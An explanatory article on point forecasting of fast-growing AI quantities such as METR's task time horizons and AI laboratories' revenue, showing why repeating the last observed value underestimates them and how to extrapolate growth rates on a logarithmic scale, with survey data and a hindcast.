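# Point forecasts of fast-growing AI quantities, and why the last observed value misleads

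## What is a point forecast, and which AI quantities grow too fast for the usual habits?

A point forecast predicts a quantity with a single number rather than a range or a probability distribution. For example, a point forecast for the question "What will the longest 80% time horizon be on 31 December?" might be "eight hours". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the time horizon as a measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete, based on the time a human expert would need for it.

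Economists, shopkeepers and weather services all make point forecasts, and most of them can start from the latest figure and adjust it a little. This method fails for a handful of AI quantities that grow so quickly that they can double, sometimes more than once, before the forecast is checked.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise planners to use forecasts for building scenarios and not as "point estimates to optimize around". Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, covers predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work, and their advice seems right for an event that may be decades off. But they also complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to learn from, and a point forecast that falls due in December supplies one within weeks. Forecasters who give a range also still have to decide where to centre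 it.

Every forecast needs a resolution, meaning the moment and the rule that fix the true value. For METR's time horizons, the choice of rule can change that value, because each evaluation takes at least a week or two and METR doesn't promise to cover every new model. In May 2026 its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the recent models that had no time horizon yet. So "the longest horizon that METR has published by 31 December" and "the longest horizon of any model on sale by 31 December" can have different answers, and the second answer may not be known until well into the new year.

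The forecast gap is the time from the date of the latest data to the date of resolution, so it includes the age of the data, which people easily forget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes a survey from around the end of 2024 in which people predicted the laboratories' revenue at the end of 2025. The survey included a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August. The forecast gap for that part was therefore sixteen months, not a year, and the true starting figure was already about $6.4 billion by December 2024.

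A last-value forecast is the prediction that the quantity will still equal its latest known value. Forecasters also call it the no-change, naive or persistence forecast. In the survey, the last-value forecast would have been $4.7 billion.

### Doubling time and the logarithmic scale

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to become twice as large at its current growth rate. If a quantity starts at V₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it stands at

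V(t) = V₀ × 2^(t/d).

Sources often give yearly growth instead of a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor of g in a year has a doubling time of 12 / log₂(g) months. For example, fourfold growth in a year is two doublings, so the doubling time is six months.

Take a time horizon of one hour that doubles every four months. After a year it is 8 hours, after two years 64, after three years 512. On ordinary graph paper the first year is a smear along the bottom edge and the last few months are a cliff. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 1 hour to 2 takes up as much room as the step from 256 to 512. Taking base-2 logarithms of the formula above gives

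log₂ V(t) = log₂ V₀ + t/d,

which is a straight line. It climbs by one unit, one doubling, every d months. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend, which is very hard to spot on the ordinary scale.

The same scale suits forecast errors. The error in doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of outcome to forecast. An error of 1 means the outcome was twice the forecast, and an error of −1 means it was half. A forecast of 10 hours for an outcome of 20 therefore has the same error as a forecast of 100 hours for an outcome of 200, although the second miss is ten times larger in hours.

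A real quantity may not follow a straight line on this scale. For the time horizon, METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to data from models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also considered a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential and later flattens. It rejected the logistic curve because the data showed no slowdown, and because data from only the early, steep part of such a curve barely constrain its ceiling.

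### What the quantities measure

To measure time horizons, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. The length of each task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable human time. METR then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length, high for short tasks and low for long ones. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon, which is always shorter, is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Neither number measures how long the agent itself works, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

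Measured growth has sped up with almost every update. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and the horizon of the best models then at around 110 minutes. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole series but only 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, from 2023 onward. METR published its newest evaluations on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article relaying The Information's account of them, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

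The doubling time is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. There is more disagreement about what the horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google.

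Annualized revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. No one publishes it officially, so forecasters piece it together from company disclosures and news reports. Epoch AI puts the total at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 ($5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic) and $30.4 billion a year later, when the total also includes Elon Musk's xAI. The total therefore grew by a factor of about 4.8 in 2025, or doubled every 5.3 months.

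A fast-growing company's annualized revenue can be far above its revenue for the whole year, though the two are easily confused. Had the laboratories' revenue grown steadily during 2025, they would have taken in only about $15 billion that year, half the annualized figure for December.

The computing power of AI chips sold is a more physical quantity. It is the total number of calculations per second that the chips can perform, usually expressed as an equivalent number of one standard chip. A forecaster needs to check whether a question covers the chips sold in one quarter or all the chips sold so far, because the two may grow at different rates. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power among the forecasting inputs that have predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. Factories and power supplies take time to build, so forecasters get some warning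 that they don't get with revenue.

Benchmark scores differ from other quantities because they have a ceiling. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and the score is usually the percentage that a model solves, so it cannot exceed 100%. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score was 2.0% when the survey that Epoch AI describes opened, and 40.7% when it resolved a year later. The score doubled more than four times in that year, but could double only about 1.3 more times before reaching 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, reports 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. A last-value forecast of 98% is excellent because the score can rise by at most two percentage points, not because progress is slow.

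### The ratio of gap to doubling time

Whether a quantity counts as fast-moving depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking. If growth continues at the same rate, the forecast gap divided by the doubling time gives the number of doublings before resolution, and a last-value forecast will be too low by that many doublings. A ratio of 1, where the outcome is twice the latest value, is a sensible threshold for "fast-moving", though even at a ratio of 0.5 the outcome is 41% above the latest value.

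| Quantity | Doubling time | 3-month gap | 6-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.6 months | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Laboratories' annualized revenue, at the pace of 2025 | 5.3 months | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Anything that doubles once a year | 12 months | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anything that grows 3% a year | about 23 years | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The bottom row is typical of the quantities on which most people learned to forecast. Over a year, the latest value is off by 3%, so a forecaster who repeats it will look competent. For the time horizon, a ratio of 3.3 means that the latest value is off by a factor of ten.

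To reach a ratio of 1, a quantity must grow twofold a year for a twelve-month gap, fourfold a year for a six-month gap, and sixteenfold a year for a three-month gap. Neither the time horizon nor revenue has sustained sixteenfold annual growth, so both have ratios slightly below 1 over three months. For chips, the twelve-month gap matters most, and the ratio there is at least 1 if the total at least doubles in a year.

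The ratio's accuracy depends on the doubling time used to calculate it. With the seven-month doubling time from METR's original paper, the time horizon would score 0.9 over six months instead of 1.7, and 1.7 over a year instead of 3.3. The choice of doubling time can therefore change whether the time horizon counts as fast-moving over six months, but over a year it is fast-moving with either doubling time.

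For the 31 December question, the gap is at least 41 days, because the newest measurements date from 20 November. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, so the same doubling time of 3.6 months can serve for both. The gap is just under 0.4 of a doubling time, which implies growth of about 30%. However, the record rises only when METR publishes a result for a better model, so it moves in jumps. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that when she made her forecasts for 2026 that January, the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after its predecessor, had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. The record may well not move over six weeks, but several jumps are likely over a year, which makes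 the average rate a much better guide for the longer period.

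## How wrong is the last observed value, and why does it work elsewhere?

If a quantity doubles every D months, a forecast that repeats the latest value V₀ will be too low by g/D doublings over a forecast gap of g months. The outcome will be V₀ × 2^(g/D), which is 2^(g/D) times the forecast, whatever the size of V₀. The table gives this factor.

| Forecast gap | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 12 months |
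|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| 3 months | 1.68 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 2.83 | 1.81 | 1.41 |
| 12 months | 8.00 | 3.28 | 2.00 |
| 18 months | 22.6 | 5.94 | 2.83 |

The error also always has the same sign, because g and D are both positive for a growing quantity. Ordinary forecasting errors tend to cancel. About half of twenty last-value forecasts of exchange rates will be too high and the rest too low, so their average error will be close to zero. But if the quantities double every seven months, nearly all twenty forecasts will be too low, and averaging them with forecasts from twenty more people who use the same method won't remove the error. Even the 10% shortfall after one month is worth correcting, because the forecaster knows its direction in advance.

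### The age of the starting figure

Part of the error comes from the age of the data. If the latest figure is a months old on the day of the forecast, resolution is w months away, and the quantity doubles every D months, the error is a/D + w/D doublings. The a/D part remains even if the question resolves the same day. For something that doubles every four months, a three-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 1.7. The revenue figure in the survey that Epoch AI describes was almost half a doubling out of date before the year in question began.

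Time horizons are already somewhat old when METR publishes them. METR waits until the model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind, and it warns of a possible "significant gap" between starting a measurement and publishing it. Whether this delay adds to the error depends on the resolution rule. If a question resolves to the longest horizon METR has published by 31 December, the forecaster can count from one publication date to the other, because the December record will also describe a model released some weeks earlier. If it resolves to the horizon of the best model on sale by 31 December, however long METR takes to measure it, the forecaster has to count from the release date of the current record holder. With a two-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the outcome is then 41% higher than under the first rule.

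A starting value can also change after publication. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so anyone who had copied a figure in February needed to look it up again.

### Records that stand still and then jump

The formula describes smooth growth, but the record time horizon moves in jumps, and between jumps the last-value forecast looks perfect.

The 80% horizon had a stretch like this in 2025. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5 reached 25 minutes that August, up from the record of 20 minutes shared by OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Opus. A 25% rise in the 112 days after METR added o3 to its results in mid-April implies a doubling time of nearly a year. One reader replied that the 25 minutes looked like strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario with ever faster growth that put the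 horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. The reader could not see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear that year. No such model appeared in 2025, but by 8 May 2026 METR had published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, 7.4 times GPT-5's.

A rough calculation shows that a few flat months are only weak evidence that progress has stopped. Suppose every new record doubles the horizon, and records arrive at random, one every 3.6 months on average, to match the growth rate reported in November. The chance of no new record in t months is then e^(−t/3.6), which is 43% for three months, 19% for six and 4% for twelve. Someone who starts with a 5% chance that progress has stopped altogether should raise it to about 11% after three flat months, 22% after six and 60% after twelve. Releases are probably more regular than this, which would make a long gap somewhat stronger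 evidence of a stop.

However, the lack of new results may be due to the evaluator. METR's results page had no new entry between 8 May and mid-August 2026, and on 8 May METR had added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues also mentions the growing difficulty of measurement. The three months without a new entry were therefore very weak evidence about the models themselves.

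Because the record moves in jumps, the error of a last-value forecast over a short gap also depends on luck. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster who repeats the record over a gap of 41 days is exactly right 69% of the time and wrong by at least one doubling the rest of the time. The formula's 0.4 of a doubling is the average across both cases. Cotra's forecast from January 2026 was followed by one of the unlucky cases. She predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, 2.3 doublings above the five-hour record at the time. About five weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record by 1.3 of those doublings.

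### Why the same forecast does well for exchange rates

Forecasters have good reasons for starting from the last value and staying near it. In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading exchange-rate models with a last-value forecast, looking up to a year ahead. None of the models reliably did better, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of variables such as interest rates, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

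An exchange rate behaves much like a random walk, a series in which each step is independent of the steps before it. The average step is called the drift. When the drift is zero, the last value is the best available forecast, and any trend in the past values is an accident that will make the forecast worse if it is extrapolated. Trading keeps the drift of prices small. If most traders expected a currency to rise 10% in a month, they would buy it today and the price would rise today. For the same reason, a company's share price already includes the growth that investors expect in its revenue. Current revenue and time horizons don't include their own expected growth, because nobody can raise today's value by buying next December's.

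The last value is also fairly hard to beat on the many ordinary series that lie between these extremes. Since the early 1980s, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the M-competitions, open contests that compare forecasting methods on large collections of mostly business and economic series. In the fourth contest, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, five of the six entries that relied purely on machine learning did worse than a last-value forecast with a seasonal correction. The winning entry beat that forecast by less than a fifth.

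It is possible to say exactly when extending a trend should beat standing still. On a logarithmic scale, let the quantity grow by μ a year on average, with random yearly movements of standard deviation σ around that average. Over a gap of g years, a last-value forecast has an expected squared error of

g²μ² + gσ².

The g²μ² term comes from ignoring the drift, and the gσ² term from random movements that no one could have predicted. A forecaster who estimates the drift from n years of history and extends it has an expected squared error of

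g²σ²/n + gσ².

Here the g²σ²/n term comes from misjudging the drift. The random term is the same in both expressions, so extending the trend is better when μ² is larger than σ²/n, or in other words when

n > (σ/μ)².

The result depends on how large the drift is relative to the noise and how much history there is to estimate the drift from, not on the length of the gap.

To take some invented but realistic numbers, a currency that drifts by 1% a year and moves randomly by 10% a year needs more than (10/1)² = 100 years of steady history before its estimated trend is worth using. An AI quantity that drifts by three doublings a year and moves randomly by one doubling a year needs only a ninth of a year, or about six weeks. If its random movements were three times as large, it would need one year. The calculation assumes that the drift stays constant, which may not hold for AI. But even a badly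 wrong estimate of the drift gives a smaller expected error than the last observed value does, as long as the estimate is above zero and below twice the true drift.

### A slow series from AI itself

The latest value also forecasts some AI series well. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied how the accuracy of a fixed language model changes as its test questions get newer. The model never improves in this set-up, although the world it is asked about keeps changing.

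Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open-source models on 12 datasets of dated questions, in fields such as medicine, patents and law. They compared two simple ways to predict a model's score in the next period from its past scores. One averages all the earlier scores, much as a standard benchmark does when it pools questions from many years. The other repeats the latest score. Compared with averaging, repeating the latest score cut the average error by about a third for yearly data and about a fifth for monthly data. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, it cut the error by 45%.

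These scores drift slowly and in no fixed direction. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did worse on newer questions in a test of predicting scientific citations, but better on newer questions in a test based on news articles. A standard upward correction would have improved the forecast for the news test and worsened the one for the citation test. There is no similar doubt about which way a record time horizon will move.

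Even so, every method that modelled how the scores changed over time did better than the last value on the monthly data. The age of the data mattered here too. On LiveCodeBench, the error in predicting next month's score more than doubled when the latest available score was twelve months old instead of one. So the newest figure is the right place to start for both slow and fast series. But the results of Thomas and colleagues don't justify stopping there when a quantity doubles every few months, because the method that did worse than the last value was an average of the whole past, which would do even worse on a steadily rising series.

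### The panel that started from 1.5 hours

A survey from spring 2026 shows how an outdated starting value and a slow growth rate combine. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects predictions from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys the public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey asked for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 and used a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

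None of these medians is a last-value forecast. The experts' median implies a doubling time of 216 days, since going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours takes log₂(3.4/1.5) = 1.18 doublings and there were 255 days from 20 April to 31 December. The superforecasters' median implies 209 days, and the public's implies 255 days.

The experts' doubling time of 216 days almost exactly matches the old trend. METR's original paper reported seven months, or about 213 days, and Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the historical figure at about 210 days, but found about 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had mentioned a possible doubling time of four months for 2024, and by the time of the survey METR had published a figure of 130.8 days for the period since 2023. Starting from the same 1.5 hours, a doubling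 time of 130.8 days gives 5.8 hours at the end of the year, and four months gives 6.4.

The panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours implies growth at the rate of earlier years, but it doesn't show that the typical expert extended the 2019 trend. The same median could come from a mix of people who expected very little growth and people who expected a great deal.

The starting value added as much error as the growth rate. On 8 May, eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published the figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows forecasts for 31 December from both starting values.

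| Starting value | No growth | Doubling every 216 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 3.1 hours | 6.6 hours | 12.0 hours |

The newer starting value would have raised the experts' forecast from 3.4 hours to 6.6 even at their own slow growth rate, and the faster rate alone would have raised it to 6.4. The 12 hours from combining both changes may be too high, because a record tends to lie above its long-run trend just after a jump and below it just before one.

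Most panelists could not have known the new figure when they answered, but the model behind it may well have existed already. Todd (2026), a member of the panel, writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had passed the three-hour mark in April, which makes sense if he counts from the model's appearance rather than from METR's publication. In that case, the baseline was out of date when the survey opened or very soon after. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9.

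After 8 May, the expert median would be right only if the record grew by just 10% in the remaining 237 days, a doubling time of nearly five years. The public's median of 3 hours was already too low.

The panel's answers to a related question imply a much sharper slowdown after 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when an AI would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every 216 days from the 1.5-hour baseline, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. If it instead grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the start of 2030, it would double only about every 29 months.

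The question resolves on 31 December 2026. In mid-August, METR's results page still listed 3 hours 6 minutes as the latest 80% figure, and in late October Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track. Faisal's report of a work week for GPT-6 Astra doesn't give a success rate. If it is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is shorter, but it is hard to tell by how much. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would give GPT-6 Astra about seven hours. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was at least eight, since its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% record in April was 1.5 hours. That ratio would give GPT-6 Astra five hours or less.

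Naam cites a much higher 80% horizon, 26.7 hours for 1 September, to argue that such figures are far too high for real work. That figure is a reconstruction from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale of model ability, not a METR measurement.

Anyone forecasting in early December should therefore check METR's November results for an 80% figure before using the one from May. The May figure, 3 hours 6 minutes, is now almost seven months old, so at a doubling time of 3.6 months it is nearly two doublings behind.

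## How is a forecast made by extending a growth rate, and which single number should be reported?

A growth-rate forecast multiplies the newest value by the growth expected over the forecast gap. The calculation is easiest on the logarithmic scale, where steady growth is a straight line:

1. Take the base-2 logarithm of each past value and note its date.
2. Estimate the average growth in doublings per year.
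3. Multiply that growth by the forecast gap, counted from the date of the newest value.
4. Add the result to the logarithm of the newest value.
5. Raise 2 to that power to get back to the original units.

Suppose a quantity rose from 10 to 40 in the past year, and the question resolves six months after the newest value. The base-2 logarithms of 10 and 40 are 3.32 and 5.32, so the quantity doubled twice in the year. At the same rate, it will double once more in half a year, which raises the logarithm to 6.32 and gives a forecast of 2^6.32, or about 80.

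If the growth estimate uses only the first value V₁ and the newest value Vₙ, with a time T between them, the five steps shrink to one formula that needs no logarithms:

forecast = Vₙ × (Vₙ/V₁)^(g/T).

In the example, this is 40 × 4^0.5 = 80.

### Two endpoints or a fitted line

The forecaster still has two choices to make: how to estimate the average growth, and where to start the extrapolation.

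Average growth across ten points depends only on the first and last values. It is the sum of all the steps divided by the time they took, and every value in between cancels out of that sum. The alternative is to use the slope of a regression line, the straight line that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to all the points. METR gets its doubling times this way. It first estimates a horizon for each model, then fits a least-squares line to the logarithms of the horizons against release dates (Moss 2026, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*).

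Which estimate is better depends on why the points scatter. If the true quantity follows a straight line and each published value is a noisy measurement of it, a high reading today has no effect on tomorrow's, so the extrapolation should start from the fitted line rather than the newest value. The regression slope is also more accurate, with about half the variance of the endpoint estimate when there are ten evenly spaced points.

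Now suppose the measurements are perfect but progress is irregular. A laboratory finds a better training method, the horizon jumps, and the next model builds on the same method. The gain is permanent, so the extrapolation should start from the newest value. Under these assumptions, the endpoint estimate of growth is the best available, but the regression slope has only about 10% more variance for ten evenly spaced points.

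Real AI series have both kinds of scatter, so the regression slope is the safer choice. It loses little accuracy with one kind and gains a lot with the other. The choice of starting point often matters more, and a bad one is harder to guard against.

### Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the second picture, in which gains and setbacks last. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with yearly drift μ and yearly shocks of standard deviation σ, and forecast it using the five steps above.

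With g for the gap in years and μ̂ for the estimated drift, the error of this forecast on the logarithmic scale is

g × (μ − μ̂) + the sum of the shocks during the gap.

The estimated drift is an average of n past yearly changes. Each change has variance σ², so their average has variance σ²/n, and multiplying the average by g multiplies its variance by g². The shocks during the gap are g independent draws, which together have variance gσ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add up to the expected squared error already given for extending a trend:

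expected squared error = σ² × (g + g²/n).

The chance term grows in proportion to the gap, but the drift term grows with its square, because an error in the growth rate is repeated every year. The two terms are equal when the gap is as long as the history. With a growth rate estimated from five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 1.2σ² one year ahead, 10σ² five years ahead and 100σ² twenty years ahead. The drift term accounts for four-fifths of the twenty-year error.

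In practice σ is unknown too. To compare technologies with different amounts of noise, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the σ they had estimated from the same short history. A short history sometimes varies little by chance, which makes the estimated σ too small and the divided errors too large. On average, using the estimate instead of the true σ multiplies the squared error by (n − 1)/(n − 3), which is 2 for five yearly changes and close to 1 for long histories.

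### How the method did on 53 technologies

A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a method can forecast. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A hindcast is a better test because it forecasts the later values using only the earlier ones.

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they used six consecutive years of data to forecast the cost in each later year, up to twenty years ahead, then moved the six-year window forward one year and repeated this. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

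The errors grew with the gap almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a random walk with independent shocks would produce. The shocks were correlated, so a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another one. A version of the model with correlated shocks matched the errors across nearly the whole range from one to twenty years. A forecaster who uses the simple formula should therefore widen the expected error by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of two.

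The errors also fell as Farmer and Lafond increased the history from 4 yearly changes to 16, the longest in their main comparison, which suggests that the growth rates of most of these technologies were fairly stable. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest gaps, though they found no significant bias up to eleven years ahead.

The selection of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full history to decide whether its cost had clearly fallen, which a forecaster partway through that history could not have done. The thirteen series they dropped include crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Time horizons and laboratory revenue were selected in a similar way, since people started forecasting them after they had grown quickly.

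Most of the 53 technologies also improved slowly by the standards of AI. The cost of solar modules fell by about 10% a year. The fastest series, DNA sequencing, halved in cost about every ten months. However, the number of doublings or halvings a forecast spans matters more than the number of years. Transistor costs halved about every seventeen months, or about fourteen times in twenty years. Few AI forecasts extend a trend over nearly that many doublings.

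Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with σ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. For a fast technology, the ratio of noise to drift is therefore around 0.8. Extending a trend beats repeating the last value once the history in years exceeds the square of that ratio, which is about 0.6 years, or seven months. For a technology that improves by 2% a year, the threshold is about three years. Trends therefore become useful sooner for fast technologies, even though their forecast errors are larger.

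Other research suggests that more elaborate methods add little. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared several rules on nearly the same data, including Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units ever produced. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best, with a generalised Moore's law, which extends a trend over time, "not far behind". They also found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 2.5% for each further year ahead they forecast. Farmer and Lafond object that Nagy and colleagues started their forecasts from a fitted line rather than the newest value, which made the short-range forecasts less accurate.

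A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared the two laws using the random-walk approach. In the vast majority of cases, their forecast errors had the same sign and a similar size. This makes sense because production often grows exponentially, and then a cost that falls with total production also falls exponentially with time. A forecaster of AI revenue or time horizons would therefore probably gain little by replacing time with another steadily growing quantity, such as computing power, which would need its own forecast.

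### A hindcast of METR's time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published on 29 January 2026, re-estimated horizons using a larger set of tasks. Its newest model was Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. METR did not add GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also from late 2025, until the following week. A forecaster on 30 January could have used the series below, which contains GPT-4 and every later model that raised the record 50% time horizon by at least a minute.

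| Model | Release | 50% horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 22 October 2024 | 20 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 |

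The first and last values are 986 days apart. Their base-2 logarithms are 1.81 and 8.32, so the horizon grew by 6.51 doublings, or one every 151 days. A regression line fitted to all ten points gives one doubling every 134 days, close to the 131 days that METR found for the period since 2023. For 24 November, the line gives 245 minutes, which is 0.38 doublings below the actual value for Claude Opus 4.5.

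Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5. The endpoint estimate gives 73/151 = 0.48 doublings over that period, so the forecast is 320 × 2^0.48, or about 447 minutes. METR's result was 719 minutes (11 hours 59 minutes). Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, 134 days after Opus 4.5. METR reported only that the model's horizon was likely at least 16 hours, so the errors in the last column are minimum values.

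| Method | Forecast for 5 February | Error in doublings | Forecast for 7 April | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 5 h 20 min | 1.17 | 5 h 20 min | at least 1.58 |
| Endpoint growth from the newest value | 7 h 27 min | 0.69 | 9 h 51 min | at least 0.70 |
| Regression growth from the newest value | 7 h 47 min | 0.62 | 10 h 40 min | at least 0.58 |
| Regression line extended | 5 h 58 min | 1.01 | 8 h 10 min | at least 0.97 |

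All four forecasts were too low, but adding growth to the newest value removed nearly half of the February error. The two ways of estimating growth give February forecasts only twenty minutes apart. The starting point matters far more, since the same regression slope gives 7 hours 47 minutes from the newest value and 5 hours 58 minutes from the regression line. The line starts too low because growth sped up in 2024, and a straight line fitted to a series that bends upward passes below its newest points. Starting from the newest value at least includes the acceleration that has already happened.

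The error also depends on the growth rate chosen. METR's rate since 2024, a doubling every 88.6 days, would have cut the February error to 0.34. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return in 2026 or 2027 to a doubling every seven months, and using that rate would have left an error of 0.82.

The formula from Farmer and Lafond shows whether the misses were unusually large. The jumps between the ten records imply random movements of about 1.35 doublings a year. With 2.7 years of history and a gap of 0.2 years, the endpoint forecast has an expected error of

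1.35 × √(0.2 + 0.2²/2.7) = 0.63 doublings.

The actual error of 0.69 is therefore ordinary. The expected error over 134 days is 0.87, so the April miss may also have been ordinary, depending on how far above 16 hours the true horizon was.

One hindcast can't rank the methods, especially when the outcome is this uncertain. The lower end of the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, so even the last-value forecast of 5 hours 20 minutes was just inside it. The case for adding growth rests on the thousands of forecasts by Farmer and Lafond and on the steady direction of METR's series. The hindcast mainly gives an idea of how large the errors are.

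Regression also protects less well against a bad measurement here than it would with evenly spaced points. GPT-4 came fourteen months before the next model, so it has a large influence on the slope. METR's previous version of the series put GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes instead of 3.5. Using the old figure would lengthen the doubling time from 151 to 167 days for the endpoint method and from 134 to 145 for the regression. Such early values are uncertain. When Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's horizons with more flexible curves, the estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases by more than METR's margin of error.

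### Mean, median or mode

The growth-rate forecast is the centre of a range of possible outcomes. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the outcome in hours has a log-normal distribution, with a long tail of high values. The most likely value, the middle value and the average are therefore all different.

Take a forecast of 10 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling. The outcome has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 5 and 20 hours. It is equally likely to be above or below 10 hours, so 10 is the median. The mean is higher, because an outcome one doubling above the median adds 10 hours while an outcome one doubling below takes away only 5. The mode, where the probability density peaks, is lower. With s for the standard deviation in natural logarithms, which is ln 2 = 0.693 for one doubling, the exact relations are

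mean = median × e^(s²/2) = 1.27 × median,

mode = median × e^(−s²) = 0.62 × median.

A forecaster who is asked for "the expected value" should therefore find out whether the person asking wants 12.7 hours or 10.

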